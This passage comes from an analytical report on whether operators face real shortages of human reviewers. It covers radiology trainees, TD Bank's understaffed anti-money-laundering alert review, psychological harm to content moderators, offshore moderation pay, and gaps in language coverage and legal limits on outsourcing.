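Extra trainees need teaching, and British consultants already spend 23 per cent of their time teaching or supervising. They spend 17 per cent reading scans with a trainee present, when they still report the scans but more slowly, and 6 per cent teaching outside reporting sessions. Divided among the 2,137 trainees, the 6 per cent comes to about an eighth of a full-time consultant's time per trainee, and the full 23 per cent to nearly half.

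On those figures, 100 extra trainees would take up the time of 12 to 47 consultants for almost six years. About 94 would finish, since 6 per cent drop out, and around 73 would be NHS consultants within three years of qualifying, if the pattern of recent cohorts holds. The NHS would then recover the lost time one to four years after the trainees qualified. This rough estimate overstates the loss, because trainees read more scans themselves as they gain experience. But training them very probably reduces capacity for the first year or two, the period that matters most to a hospital manager with a backlog and an annual budget.

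A shortage can also reduce training even when nobody decides to cut it. One British trainee reported in the College's census having had "very little one-on-one training time with consultants" because the consultants were so busy. Temporary consultants contribute less to teaching than permanent ones, and they make up 19 per cent of the consultant workforce in small acute hospitals. Hiring freezes also keep new trainees out, because newly qualified radiologists can stay in their training posts for a period of grace while they look for a job, and nobody new can take the post until they leave. An estimated 45 per cent of those who finished training in 2025 were still in that period at the end of the year.

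An operator that can wait has good reason to train new reviewers, even though training temporarily reduces review capacity. An operator with a deadline may prefer to remove the check if it is allowed to, because removal saves reviewers' time immediately, while training takes up more of it.

### Compliance analysts and the TD Bank case

Measured training times and turnover are hard to find for the analysts who check anti-money-laundering (AML) alerts, so surveys are often used instead. RegTech Analyst's *Top 10 AML challenges banks face in 2025* describes a survey that the research firm Celent conducted for the software company Hawk, in which 77 per cent of respondents had difficulty hiring and keeping skilled analysts. The next most common problem was false alarms, at 40 per cent. Hawk promotes its software as a way to handle more alerts with little extra hiring, so a shortage of analysts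 is good for its business. The trade-press article gives no sample size. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show what the banks were offering to pay or whether their managers had permission to hire.

At TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, managers often did not have that permission. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to failing to guard against money laundering and to conspiring to launder money. Argentieri, speaking for the prosecutors in *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, said the bank had "placed profits over compliance". The bank admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *TD Bank N.A. plea agreement* (2024) that senior executives had enforced a "flat cost paradigm", under which no department's budget was to rise from year to year. It spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in the 2021 financial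 year than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26 per cent. In a 2019 email, the executive in charge of the programme referred to the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance.

The budget affected human review in two ways. First, it reduced the number of alerts. From 2014 to late 2022 the bank added no new rules to its monitoring software and removed at least nine. According to the plea agreement, almost all of the few changes the bank made were intended to produce fewer alerts, which lowered the cost of reviewing them. Between 2018 and April 2024 the software did not screen 92 per cent of transactions, worth $18.3 trillion, because the bank had left out most cheques and all domestic electronic transfers of a common type. Because the software raised no alerts about these payments for analysts to review, counts of reviewers or overdue alerts would not have shown that this human check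 had been removed.

The other effect was a backlog of alerts that the software did raise. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces the rules, describes this in more detail in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), though the bank neither admitted nor denied the parts that go beyond its guilty plea. In 2016 the head of the investigations unit reported a shortage of more than a dozen full-time staff, but recommended waiting to hire and extending temporary contracts. By 2018 the backlog exceeded 70,000 alerts. One manager wrote that the bank "won't hire" more people for the team, and the following year that requests for staff had gone unanswered for several quarters. When a senior executive called the situation "really concerning", the head of the global programme suggested looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor" and to cut the time analysts spent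 on each case.

TD brought in contractors, whose work some of its employees described as "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent". The practice seems fairly common, since American Banker's *How staffing inadequacies are driving AML troubles* reports that banks under orders to fix their controls sometimes hire contractors in a hurry. TD cleared the backlog in 2020, after hiring more permanent staff, paying overtime and changing its procedures.

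Progress on the alerts had meanwhile created a second queue, because more investigations led to more requests to close suspicious accounts. Until about the summer of 2019, a single employee reviewed those requests for personal and other retail accounts. Customers whose accounts were waiting to be closed received more than $5 billion between 2018 and 2021. An operator that adds reviewers at one stage may need more at the next, which a staffing formula for a single job will not show.

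By 2022 TD's anti-money-laundering staff had fallen below its 2020 level, although alerts were still increasing. While under investigation, the bank nearly doubled that staff in the six months to May 2024. This is strong evidence that people had been available to hire, but weaker evidence that qualified people had been. FinCEN counted staff but did not measure how well the new employees reviewed alerts, and anyone who joined in April had little time to gain experience by May. TD may also have hired some of the new staff from rival banks.

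TD is an extreme case, which is why prosecutors pursued it, and the banks in Hawk's survey may not have behaved the same way. But it suggests a different reading of the 77 per cent. A TD manager asked about hiring in 2019 could truthfully have reported serious difficulties, and the bank's own budget would have been the cause.

### Junior posts as a training route

Many senior reviewers learned the job by doing junior work. If software takes over that work, people may lose this route to senior posts, and an operator could run short of the senior reviewers it still needs. RegTech Analyst's *AI and the end of level 1 compliance roles* presents this argument from WorkFusion, a company that sells AI for compliance work. Banks have traditionally had many junior analysts who check alerts, fewer investigators above them and a handful of senior experts. WorkFusion argues that AI now does much of the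 work of the first two groups, and that banks can no longer rely on junior analysts as the source of future investigators. It treats this as an opportunity and advises banks to hire people who already have both investigative and technical skills, but it does not explain where those people would have learned to investigate.

A hypothetical bank has 200 junior analysts and promotes 5 per cent of them each year, which gives it 10 new investigators annually. If a fifth of its investigators leave each year, it can sustain 50. The bank then automates most of the junior work and keeps 40 juniors. At the same promotion rate, it gains 2 investigators a year and can sustain only 10. But it would still have about 32 after three years and 25 after five, so the savings would appear long before the shortage did.

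The bank could avoid this outcome because it needs only 10 new investigators a year, not the other 190 juniors. It could promote a quarter of the remaining 40 each year, if enough of them were good. Or it could hire 10 people specifically to learn the job. They could work through old cases with known outcomes, or check a random sample of the alerts that the software has closed, which would also test the software. But full-time learners would not cover their salaries with useful work, as junior analysts used to. Each bank would also be tempted to let its rivals pay for the training and then hire the people they had trained. English hospitals, which share the cost of radiology training places, already turn down some of those places.

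WorkFusion's argument includes no data on how many junior posts have gone or how many investigators started in them, and evidence from other occupations is indirect. In British radiology, three-quarters of departments now use AI, yet the number of trainees has grown by about 5 per cent a year over the past five years. This is weak evidence on whether AI reduces training, because nearly three-quarters of the departments that use AI to help interpret images report no effect on their workload, so the software has not taken over the work that trainees learn from.

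Automation could also lengthen or shorten the training itself. UNI Global Union argues that AI leaves moderators with the more complex cases. If so, new recruits would lose the easy cases on which people normally start. Disability examiners, by contrast, might be ready sooner if they no longer had to master one of the most cumbersome steps in a claim, a five-part assessment of whether an applicant's skills would transfer to other work. The auditors recommended that SSA consider AI for that step. A bank could test WorkFusion's claim by using its personnel records to compare how many of its investigators began as junior analysts before and after it automated their work, and how the two groups perform on the same cases.

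## Psychological harm as a reason for leaving

Some moderators leave because the work makes them ill. If many leave, a platform could run short of moderators even though training takes only weeks and plenty of people apply. The harm also gives operators a reason to automate even without a shortage, since work can be too dangerous to give even to willing people.

### How the work injures people

Much of the harm comes from what moderators watch. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, surveyed 134 African moderators, and 66 per cent reported seeing distressing material several times a day, including suicide, child abuse and cruelty to animals. Fifteen also gave interviews. Some had answered advertisements for "customer service" or translation jobs, and one had trained on videos with no violence in them. Many found out what the job was only after moving to another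 country.

Quotas leave little time to recover. Moderators told UNI Global Union that bonuses for output made up as much as half their pay. At some companies, a moderator who misjudged a disturbing video had to rewatch it until they judged it correctly. One team leader gave all the sexually explicit material to a single worker, who was thought to be the best at reviewing it. Employers also track how much of a shift each moderator spends active. One of the African moderators kept refreshing an empty queue to avoid looking idle.

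Secrecy agreements stop moderators from telling their families what they have seen, and some would keep quiet anyway because people judge them for watching it. They can talk to the employer's counsellors, but interviewees believed that the counsellors repeated what they heard to managers. Insecure contracts add to the strain. One moderator said the company gave colleagues two days' notice that it would not renew their contracts. Several moderators' work permits had expired while their employer was meant to be renewing them, so they feared the police and could not visit home.

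The evidence on exposure to distressing material is stronger than the evidence on working conditions. The survey measured how often people saw such material, and those who saw it more often were more distressed. Its findings on quotas, secrecy and permits come from interviews and written comments, which show how these conditions could cause harm but not how much harm they add.

### Trauma, burnout and moral distress

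*Traumatic stress* involves unwanted memories, avoidance of anything that brings them back, and constant alertness. Psychologists call it secondary when it comes from witnessing what happened to other people, as it usually does for content moderators. *Burnout* is exhaustion and hopelessness after a long period of demanding work, and even a moderator who only removed spam could suffer from it. *Moral distress* comes from having to act against one's own judgment, for instance by leaving up a post that policy allows but that seems likely to get somebody hurt.

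Traumatic stress, burnout and moral distress each need a different remedy. Seeing less graphic material should reduce traumatic stress, while lower quotas would probably do more for burnout. Moderators with moral distress would need some power to challenge the policy. The main surveys of moderators measure general distress, traumatic stress or burnout, but not moral distress, so it is unclear how many people leave because of it.

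Most of these surveys rely on screening questionnaires. Abdelkadir and colleagues measured distress with the CORE-10, which has ten questions about the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. A total of 20 or more indicates moderate-to-severe distress, and 25 or more severe distress. A high score doesn't identify the cause, which could be a bereavement or unpaid rent. To diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a clinician has to establish what the person was exposed to and whether the symptoms follow from it. Exposure at work can count, even if the person only saw recordings. In *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024) describe a moderator with PTSD whom they saw at a hospital in Barcelona. A single case shows that moderation can cause the disorder, but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

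### What the surveys found

Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited their 134 moderators through online groups, with help from moderators who belonged to them. Distressed people may have been more likely to take part, and many of the groups had links to a union. Of those who answered, 62 per cent had left moderation. The average CORE-10 distress score was 21.9, and 55 per cent were in the moderate-to-severe range or above. More than a quarter said they were still using drugs or medication to cope.

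For comparison, the researchers used a study of a very different workplace. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed an international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. About 160 of its roughly 200 moderators replied, too many for the results to come only from the unhappiest staff.

| Group | People | Average CORE-10 score |
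|---|---|---|
| Former Meta moderators, Africa (Abdelkadir and colleagues) | 49 | 25.9 |
| Former TikTok moderators, Africa (Abdelkadir and colleagues) | 34 | 21.1 |
| Current TikTok moderators, Africa (Abdelkadir and colleagues) | 44 | 17.2 |
| Current moderators at one company, mostly in Asia and North America (Spence and DeMarco) | 160 | 10.7 |

The African average is about twice the company's, but everyone at the company was still in the job. Comparing only current moderators reduces the gap from 11 points to 6.5. That is still large, but we can't attribute it to location alone because the two groups did different work. Only 29 per cent of the company's moderators saw distressing content every day.

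The percentages are harder to compare than the averages. Spence and DeMarco put 24 per cent of the company's moderators in the "moderate-to-severe" range, but their range appears to start at 15 instead of 20. With a threshold of 15, the figure for current TikTok moderators in Africa would be 64 per cent. Abdelkadir and colleagues also report that 47 per cent of all TikTok moderators scored 20 or more, but their own counts show that this figure is for former moderators only. For current and former TikTok moderators together, it is 38 per cent.

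It isn't clear whether the company's moderators are unusually distressed. Spence and DeMarco give the general population's average as 4.7, less than half the moderators' score. Abdelkadir and colleagues give it as 9.9, which would make the moderators close to normal. A comparison with students is a little more informative, since 17 per cent of students scored in the same range as 24 per cent of the moderators.

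Comparing moderators within the company gives better evidence that the content itself does harm. Those who saw distressing material daily scored 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less than once a month, after adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the job. They had the same employer, so differences between companies can't explain the gap. But the moderators decided what counted as distressing, and someone already unwell may find more of the material upsetting.

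### The Kenyan diagnoses

The best-known diagnoses come from a legal dispute in Kenya between former Facebook moderators, Meta and its contractor Sama. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite a December 2024 *Guardian* report that more than 140 moderators had been diagnosed with severe PTSD from exposure to murders, suicides, child sexual abuse and terrorism. Clinical diagnoses are stronger evidence of illness than questionnaire scores. But these diagnoses don't give a rate for moderators in general, because people who are ill are more likely to sue, and claimants have money at stake.

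The dispute was still going on in November 2026. Ngugi (2026) describes it in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* as a test of whether Meta can avoid responsibility for people it never formally employed. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights group, was calling for compensation and for investigations of the companies. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that thirty former moderators are claiming 120 million Kenyan shillings each.

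Meta settled a similar American case in 2020 for $52 million, to be shared among thousands of moderators, and a Spanish court ruled that one moderator's mental illness was due to the job. Until a court or a settlement makes the operator pay, the moderator bears most of the cost of an injury. Having to pay gives the operator more reason to protect its moderators, but also to replace them with software.

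### How many people leave because of it

None of these studies shows how much turnover the harm causes. In the African survey, former TikTok moderators were more distressed than current ones, which Abdelkadir and colleagues take as a sign that the harm lasts after people leave. But the same gap would appear if the most distressed moderators had quit first, and only in that case would it be evidence that distress makes moderators leave. Unemployment may also explain some of the gap, since former moderators who had found other work scored about 4 points lower on distress than those who had not. A survey taken at a single point in time can't separate these explanations.

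*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) tracked 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, where the researchers also work. Average secondary traumatic stress, on a scale from 10 to 50, was 21.1 in the moderators' first three months and 21.2 about a year later. Burnout rose by about one point on a similar scale. TaskUs screens applicants for resilience and gives moderators paid time for a training programme in coping skills. The researchers suggest that the programme protected the moderators, but the study had no comparison group without it, so we can't tell whether it did.

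Only 131 of the 311 participants completed the third survey. Savio and colleagues could not tell whether the others had quit, joined too late to reach it or chosen not to answer. Their published averages imply that, at the second survey, the 180 who did not complete the third had scored 1.7 points higher on burnout and 1.8 points higher on traumatic stress than the 131 who did. That would fit with harmed people leaving their jobs sooner, but the differences are small and some of the 180 may still have been in the job.

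The share of moderators who are distressed doesn't show what share leave because of it. Many stay because they need the wage. Migrants who quit may also lose the right to live in the country, and former moderators said that other employers saw little value in their experience. Volunteers lose no wage by leaving, so their behavior may better indicate whether people would leave if they could afford to. Spence and DeMarco cite research in which burnout and harmful content led some volunteer moderators to quit, but this doesn't show how often paid staff leave for those reasons.

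Other moderators are laid off against their wishes. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a contractor in Barcelona laid off 2,062 people in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) describes a similar cut in Kenya, though some of those workers may not have been moderators. Some people in such layoffs will have been ill, but they did not lose their jobs because of their illness.

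The missing figure, the share of turnover caused by psychological harm, makes a large difference to staffing. In the earlier example, 1,000 moderators with 5 per cent monthly turnover required 55 hires a month. Preventing all the harm would cut that to 26 if harm caused half the turnover, but only to 49 if it caused a tenth. An employer could estimate this share by matching survey scores with its records of who left and why, and by contacting people after they had left.

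Harm could also reduce the number of people who apply, but only if applicants know about it and have other choices. Where unemployment is high and the job is advertised as "customer service", an operator may keep finding enough recruits to avoid a shortage, even if the work injures many of them.

### The case for handing the work to software

The argument for automation is that the worst material injures a substantial share of the people who review it, and nobody has found a reliable way to make the work safe. On this view, if software can recognise the material, platforms should stop showing it to people, however many are willing to review it. Martinez-Sadurni and colleagues write that the psychological toll and the growing volume of content have already encouraged automation. However, they are psychiatrists describing a patient and did not investigate why platforms made their decisions.

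Some moderators also want software to take over at least some of their work. One former Meta moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that there are cases "that should not be handled by human beings at all" and that a computer should act on them automatically. Interviewees also wanted software to sort the remaining cases by type, so that they would know what was coming. They doubted it could do the whole job.

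One reply is that people still do other dangerous jobs, with better protection. UNI Global Union points out that some Canadian police departments move staff out of child abuse and homicide units after a set time, and that emergency dispatchers in some places have no productivity targets when they return to work after a traumatic call. This is a good argument for protecting moderators, but it doesn't fully answer the case for automation, because software can delete a video of a murder even though it can't attend the scene in place of the police. Whether people should still check the software's decisions depends on how well protection works and how often the software would wrongly delete something like evidence of a war crime.

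### Limits on exposure

UNI Global Union proposes that moderators spend no more than one hour a day, or five hours a week, on the most disturbing material. If moderators work eight-hour days, an operator can meet this limit without extra staff as long as such material takes up no more than an eighth of the team's time. If it takes up a quarter, or 200 of the 800 hours that 100 moderators work each day, the operator would need 200 moderators, and the existing work would fill only half their time. The limit could therefore create a shortage of moderators, although the operator could also meet it by giving the excess material to software.

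The limit might also work better if it were weekly. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who saw distressing content weekly or monthly were hardly more distressed than those who saw it less often, but those who saw it daily were much more distressed. A limit of an hour a day would still allow daily exposure. The survey measured how often people saw the material, not for how long, so a trial would be needed to find out whether one longer session a week is safer than five short ones. Spence and DeMarco recommend rotating moderators between types of content, but they base this on research into other high-exposure jobs, not on a trial with moderators.

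Letting moderators opt out of the worst content does not protect them if they lose money by doing so. Two moderators told the union that they could switch off such content, but that they then received few or no tasks and no pay for the time.

### Blurring and greyscale

Several platforms let moderators blur an image or remove its colour. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, tested both in an online simulation. They asked 309 people to judge 32 images, most of them disturbing, and randomly assigned each person to see them in colour, in greyscale or blurred. Participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups, and neither blurring nor greyscale reduced the unwanted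 memories.

In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. The 110 who picked blurring or greyscale mostly believed it had helped, but they did no better than the others. They rated their unwanted memories as more distressing, perhaps because sensitive people were more likely to choose a modified image. Participants who saw blurred images said they tried hard to imagine the missing details, which might explain why blurring protected them so little.

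Few of the participants had worked as moderators, and none faced a full shift, a quota or a video. Lewitzka and colleagues describe an earlier trial with working moderators, who reviewed ordinary images for two weeks and then modified ones for two weeks. Greyscale increased positive mood among 76 moderators, blurring reduced it among another 37, and neither changed negative mood. The moderators knew which images were modified, so their expectations may have affected their answers. In another experiment, people acting as moderators felt better with a blur they could adjust than with no blur, but a fixed blur made no difference. Control over each image may therefore matter more than the blur itself.

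Even if blurring worked, quotas could discourage moderators from using it. Moderators told UNI Global Union that they had to remove the blur to see the details they were labelling, and that using it lowered their performance scores. In Lewitzka and colleagues' simulation, people identified clear violations about equally well in every format, but they were not under time pressure. These trials measured moods and memories, and did not record whether anyone stayed in the job longer.

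### Care and pay

All fifteen African interviewees found their employers' wellness programmes unhelpful. One calculated that the two therapists on a shift could see at most 42 of more than 200 staff in a day. At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, 61 per cent said the wellbeing service made them feel heard or valued. Those who used it had slightly fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but were no less distressed overall. This comparison may underestimate the benefit, because people who are struggling have more reason to seek help. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed, which supports the interviewees' request for therapists from outside the company.

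Better pay would probably keep more people in the job and let them pay for their own therapist, but it would not make the videos less disturbing. In the African survey, wellbeing was about 1.5 points lower on a 7-to-35 scale for each step up in length of service, from under one year to over three. If the work caused that decline, a bonus for staying would increase the harm to each person who accepted it. High turnover exposes more people to the work, but each for less time. Lower turnover therefore does not prove that a workplace has become safer.

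### Who gets the remaining cases

UNI Global Union says that AI leaves the complex cases to moderators, but these are not always the disturbing ones. Software that easily recognises a beheading may misclassify a sarcastic insult, so the effect on moderators depends on which posts the software handles.

If a queue of 1,000 posts contains 100 graphic ones, a moderator who reviews 200 posts a day sees about 20 graphic posts a day. If software handles 800 of the harmless posts, half of the remaining posts are graphic, and the moderator sees 100 a day. People still see the same total number of graphic posts, but the posts are divided among fewer people. If the software instead handles 90 of the graphic posts, the moderator sees about two a day.

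Building the software can also expose people to disturbing material. Kenyan workers at Sama labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to help make ChatGPT safer. Total exposure could still fall, because software trained on one set of labels can screen millions of later posts.

One former TikTok moderator suggested sending dangerous material to a separate queue, where a few people with long breaks and special treatment would check the software's decisions. A small team would be cheaper to protect and pay well than a workforce of thousands. But unless its members spent most of their days on other work, they would be exposed to this material daily, and daily exposure was associated with the highest distress in Spence and DeMarco's survey.

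## Hiring reviewers in lower-wage countries

An operator that cannot recruit or keep enough reviewers at home can hire them abroad. Economists call this offshore wage arbitrage when the operator does so because wages for the same work are lower there. It has given platforms access to far more moderators, but it works less well for languages with few speakers and for jobs that must legally be done in a particular place.

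### From the platform to the moderator

Platforms rarely employ their overseas moderators directly. They contract with an outsourcing company, whose local subsidiary or office hires the moderators. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes how Sama, a San Francisco company, provided most of Facebook's moderators for Africa from its Nairobi office. One recruit had taught science to university students in another country.

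According to UNI Global Union, the platform largely determines the training, policies, software and performance targets, while the contractor is the legal employer. A moderator who wants more time per video therefore has to ask a company that may not be free to grant it. In several cases, moderators who complained or tried to organise faced threats to move the contract to another country.

Two of the largest contractors are Teleperformance, which employs about 490,000 people, and Concentrix, which employs about 450,000, though most of them do work other than moderation, such as customer service. A platform that wants 500 more moderators can ask a company of this size to find them wherever recruiting is easiest.

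### What moderators earn

Most public pay figures come from payslips and former moderators. Billy Perrigo reported the Kenyan figures below in *Time*, Adrian Chen the Philippine one in *Wired*, and Casey Newton the American one in *The Verge*. The Irish figure is what Chris Gray earned as a moderator in Dublin before he sued Facebook and its contractor.

| Country | Year | Pay | Local context |
|---|---|---|---|
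| Kenya | 2022 | About $1.46 an hour after tax, or $2.20 for staff from abroad | More than twice the minimum wage for a general labourer in Nairobi |
| Philippines | 2013 | $312 a month, or about $1.80 an hour | Low even for moderators there |
| Ireland | 2017–18 | €12.98 an hour before tax and bonuses | Minimum wage of €9.25 to €9.55 |
| United States (Arizona) | 2019 | $15 an hour before tax | State minimum wage of $11 |

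The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) describes moderators in India as low-paid but gives no figure. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* mentions pay as low as $10 a day, or $1.25 an hour for an eight-hour shift.

These figures are old and not strictly comparable, but the gap is so large that this matters little. The Arizona moderator earned about ten times as much as the Kenyan one, or perhaps nine times as much after American taxes. Yet the Kenyan wage was well above the local minimum, so a contractor could attract applicants while paying very little by American standards.

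The platform saves less than the wage gap suggests, because it pays the contractor's fee rather than the reviewers' wages. Perrigo reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling disturbing text, while the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The rest had to cover supervisors, offices, quality checks, taxes and any profit. If moderation contracts are similar, a contractor could double its moderators' pay and raise the platform's bill by only about a sixth.

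### How moving the work delays the choice

Suppose a platform buys 10,000 hours of review a week in its own country at $30 an hour, of which $15 is wages, and each hour is worth $40 to it. (Apart from the Sama fee and wage, the figures in this example are invented.) The number of posts then doubles. If the supply elasticity is 1, the platform has to double everyone's wage to get twice the hours. Including the raise for existing reviewers, each extra hour costs $60, so the platform leaves the extra posts to software.

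If the platform can buy the extra 10,000 hours in Nairobi for $12.50 each, it keeps people on those posts. Suppose the need for review keeps growing by 15 per cent a year and all the growth goes to Nairobi. After six or seven years, the contractor has to supply 40,000 hours. With the same elasticity, the wage there rises from $2 to $8, but the fee rises only to $18.50, and each of the additional 30,000 hours costs $20.50. The platform still has no reason to remove the check, because wages are a small part of the fee.

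The real supply may be even more elastic than this. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report on data work in Asia and Africa, lists high youth unemployment and weak regulation among the conditions that encourage outsourcing there. However, Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* describes the market as a monopsony, in which a few buyers have most of the bargaining power. An employer with that power may deliberately hire fewer people than it could, because attracting more would mean raising everyone's pay. It could then have unfilled posts even in a city with many willing applicants.

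A platform that says it can't find moderators for ordinary English-language posts should have to explain why it couldn't find them abroad, not just show that too few people applied at home. It may have good reasons, such as security or legal restrictions.

### Moderators in India

*To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) studies how moderators in India make decisions. The researchers interviewed 16 moderators and watched some of them work over screen share. The moderators judged posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East.

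Moderators typically had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 19 seconds each without a break. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the training as vague and say that moderators had to be at least 95 per cent accurate. A moderator who just met that target would get about 75 items wrong per shift.

The time pressure affected moderators' decisions. On one platform, reducing a post's visibility took four steps, while removing it took two. A moderator who needed to keep pace skipped posts that called for reduced visibility, so impersonators' posts often stayed up until someone else dealt with them. In other cases, moderators removed posts that were innocent in context.

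They also relied heavily on automated tools. Software highlighted words that might break the rules, and a supervisor told one moderator to make sure none of them remained on a profile. The researchers watched her remove them without considering the context. This is very close to nominal review, since the software in effect made the decision. A platform could count her as a human reviewer but would lose little by letting the software delete the words itself.

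Chatterjee told the University of Queensland that workers are unlikely to complain because of India's employment crisis, and that many are new graduates who see the job as a way into the industry. One freelance moderator's work group received a message that people who could not meet their targets "may leave".

Sixteen interviews can't show how common these practices are. The study also did not compare the moderators with people doing the same job in a richer country, so American or Irish moderators might take the same shortcuts under the same quota. Low wages do not require short reviews. A 19-second review costs about 16 cents at the invented home rate of $30 an hour, and the same money would buy 46 seconds at Sama's $12.50. Platforms could use cheaper labour to spend more time on each post, but the interviews suggest they mainly used it to review more posts.

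### Languages

Moving work abroad is easiest where many people speak the required language. Where few do, contractors often recruit speakers from neighbouring countries, according to UNI Global Union. The Kenyan payslips show that Sama paid staff from elsewhere in Africa about 50% more than Kenyans, including a relocation bonus, which was a difference of about 75 cents an hour.

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes large platforms report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. In X's *DSA Transparency Report* for a period before the EU standardised these reports in 2025, 1,117 of 1,275 moderators worked mainly in English. X had 69 for German, 67 for French, 15 for Spanish, and one each for Italian and Bulgarian. Even counting secondary languages, it had nobody listed for half of the EU's 24 official languages, including Dutch and Swedish.

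TikTok's figures for 2024–25, collected by INACH, a network of organisations that work against online hate, are very different.

| Language | TikTok moderators (INACH) | X moderators, primary language (X) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,524 | 1,117 |
| German | 532 | 69 |
| French | 509 | 67 |
| Italian | 290 | 1 |
| Portuguese | 160 | 5 |
| Bulgarian | 38 | 1 |
| Estonian | 17 | None listed |
| Danish | 15 | None listed |

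X had one Italian-speaking moderator, but TikTok found 290, so a shortage of Italian speakers can't explain X's number. TikTok has slightly fewer moderators for Danish than for Estonian, even though Danish has several times as many speakers. Higher wages in Denmark may be part of the reason, but Danish users may also post less that needs review.

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators with the amount of content in each language. On X, Italian and Bulgarian had similar numbers of moderators, although Italian posts were 78 times as common. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic averaged 7.5 per cent as many moderators per unit of content as English on X, and 55 per cent as many on YouTube. These languages have hundreds of millions of speakers, many in countries with low wages, so they should be among the best covered if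 a shortage of people were the main limit.

The same study estimates that about 16 million EU users of X live in countries where the platform has no moderator for the national language. This estimate depends on the platforms' own user numbers, which are not very reliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first standardised reports from eight platforms and found problems in all of them. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. The older X report also has a discrepancy, as its table of how long moderators have been in the job adds up to 1,329 people, 54 more than X says it employs.

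A real shortage is more plausible for smaller languages and regional dialects. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic dialects, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, all of which have little text available for training AI models. Software is therefore likely to be weakest in some of the languages where contractors would find it hardest to recruit reviewers. Removing human review would do more damage in those languages than in English, but a platform with few users in such a language has little money at stake.

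Translation can help, but it loses some of what a native speaker would notice. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, researchers showed people objectionable and neutral posts in Mandarin and in English translation. English-speaking reviewers judged the harm in the translated posts differently from native Mandarin speakers. Better translation software should reduce the problem, but a reviewer in Manila could read a correct translation and still not know that a harmless-looking nickname refers to a murdered politician.

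### Licensed and legally protected work

Licensing rules can restrict who does the work even where language is not a barrier. Where American law requires a licensed physician to review a refusal, an insurer can pay a doctor in Manila without an American licence to summarise the medical record, but not to make the decision. Outsourcing doesn't necessarily add reviewers either, because the work may go to people already in the workforce, such as the NHS consultants who also read scans for private companies.

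Anti-money-laundering work is easier to move abroad, though not all of it. An American statute, 31 U.S.C. 5318(h)(5), requires that the duty to establish, maintain and enforce a bank's programme "remain the responsibility of, and be performed by, persons in the United States" whom regulators can reach and supervise. Depending on how strictly it is read, this could cover every analyst who closes an alert or only the people who run the programme.

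FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a rule proposed in April, takes the looser reading. The officer in charge of the programme must be in the United States, but staff and contractors abroad may carry out "certain" functions. In response to an earlier proposal, banks had told FinCEN that many of them already had compliance staff overseas and that bringing the work back would be extremely costly and disruptive. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the rule as a proposal in late October.

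The passage on overseas staff does not list the permitted functions. They probably include collecting customers' documents, comparing names with sanctions lists and making the first check of alerts. If so, an analyst in India could recommend closing an alert, as long as the officer in the United States remained responsible for the programme.

Work on suspicious activity reports, which banks send to the authorities, is much harder to move overseas. Existing rules generally forbid sharing these reports with people outside the United States. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* lists a bank's foreign head office or controlling company as an exception. The restriction also limits the first check of an alert, since an analyst abroad usually can't see whether the bank has already reported the same customer. A bank could move most of its alerts overseas and still lack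 enough investigators at home for the cases sent back. TD Bank had a similar problem when clearing its alerts created a second queue of accounts to close.

### Whether offshore review is a full substitute

There is little reason to think that a trained moderator in Nairobi is worse than one in Arizona at judging a post in plain English that clearly breaks a rule. Location is more likely to matter for posts that depend on context. The Mandarin experiment suggests that distance from the language changes people's judgments, but it tested translation, not offshore moderators. To measure the effect of location, researchers would have to give moderators in two countries the same posts, quota and training, then compare their errors.

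Platforms can recheck decisions, but this reduces the saving. In the invented example, a 19-second review costs 16 cents at home and just under 7 cents in Nairobi. If a one-minute recheck at home costs 50 cents, the saving disappears once moving the reviews abroad leads to extra rechecks on about one post in five. A platform could also have the rechecks done abroad. X says its quality checks come from a team within its contractor's staff, which is cheaper but lets the contractor help judge its own work.

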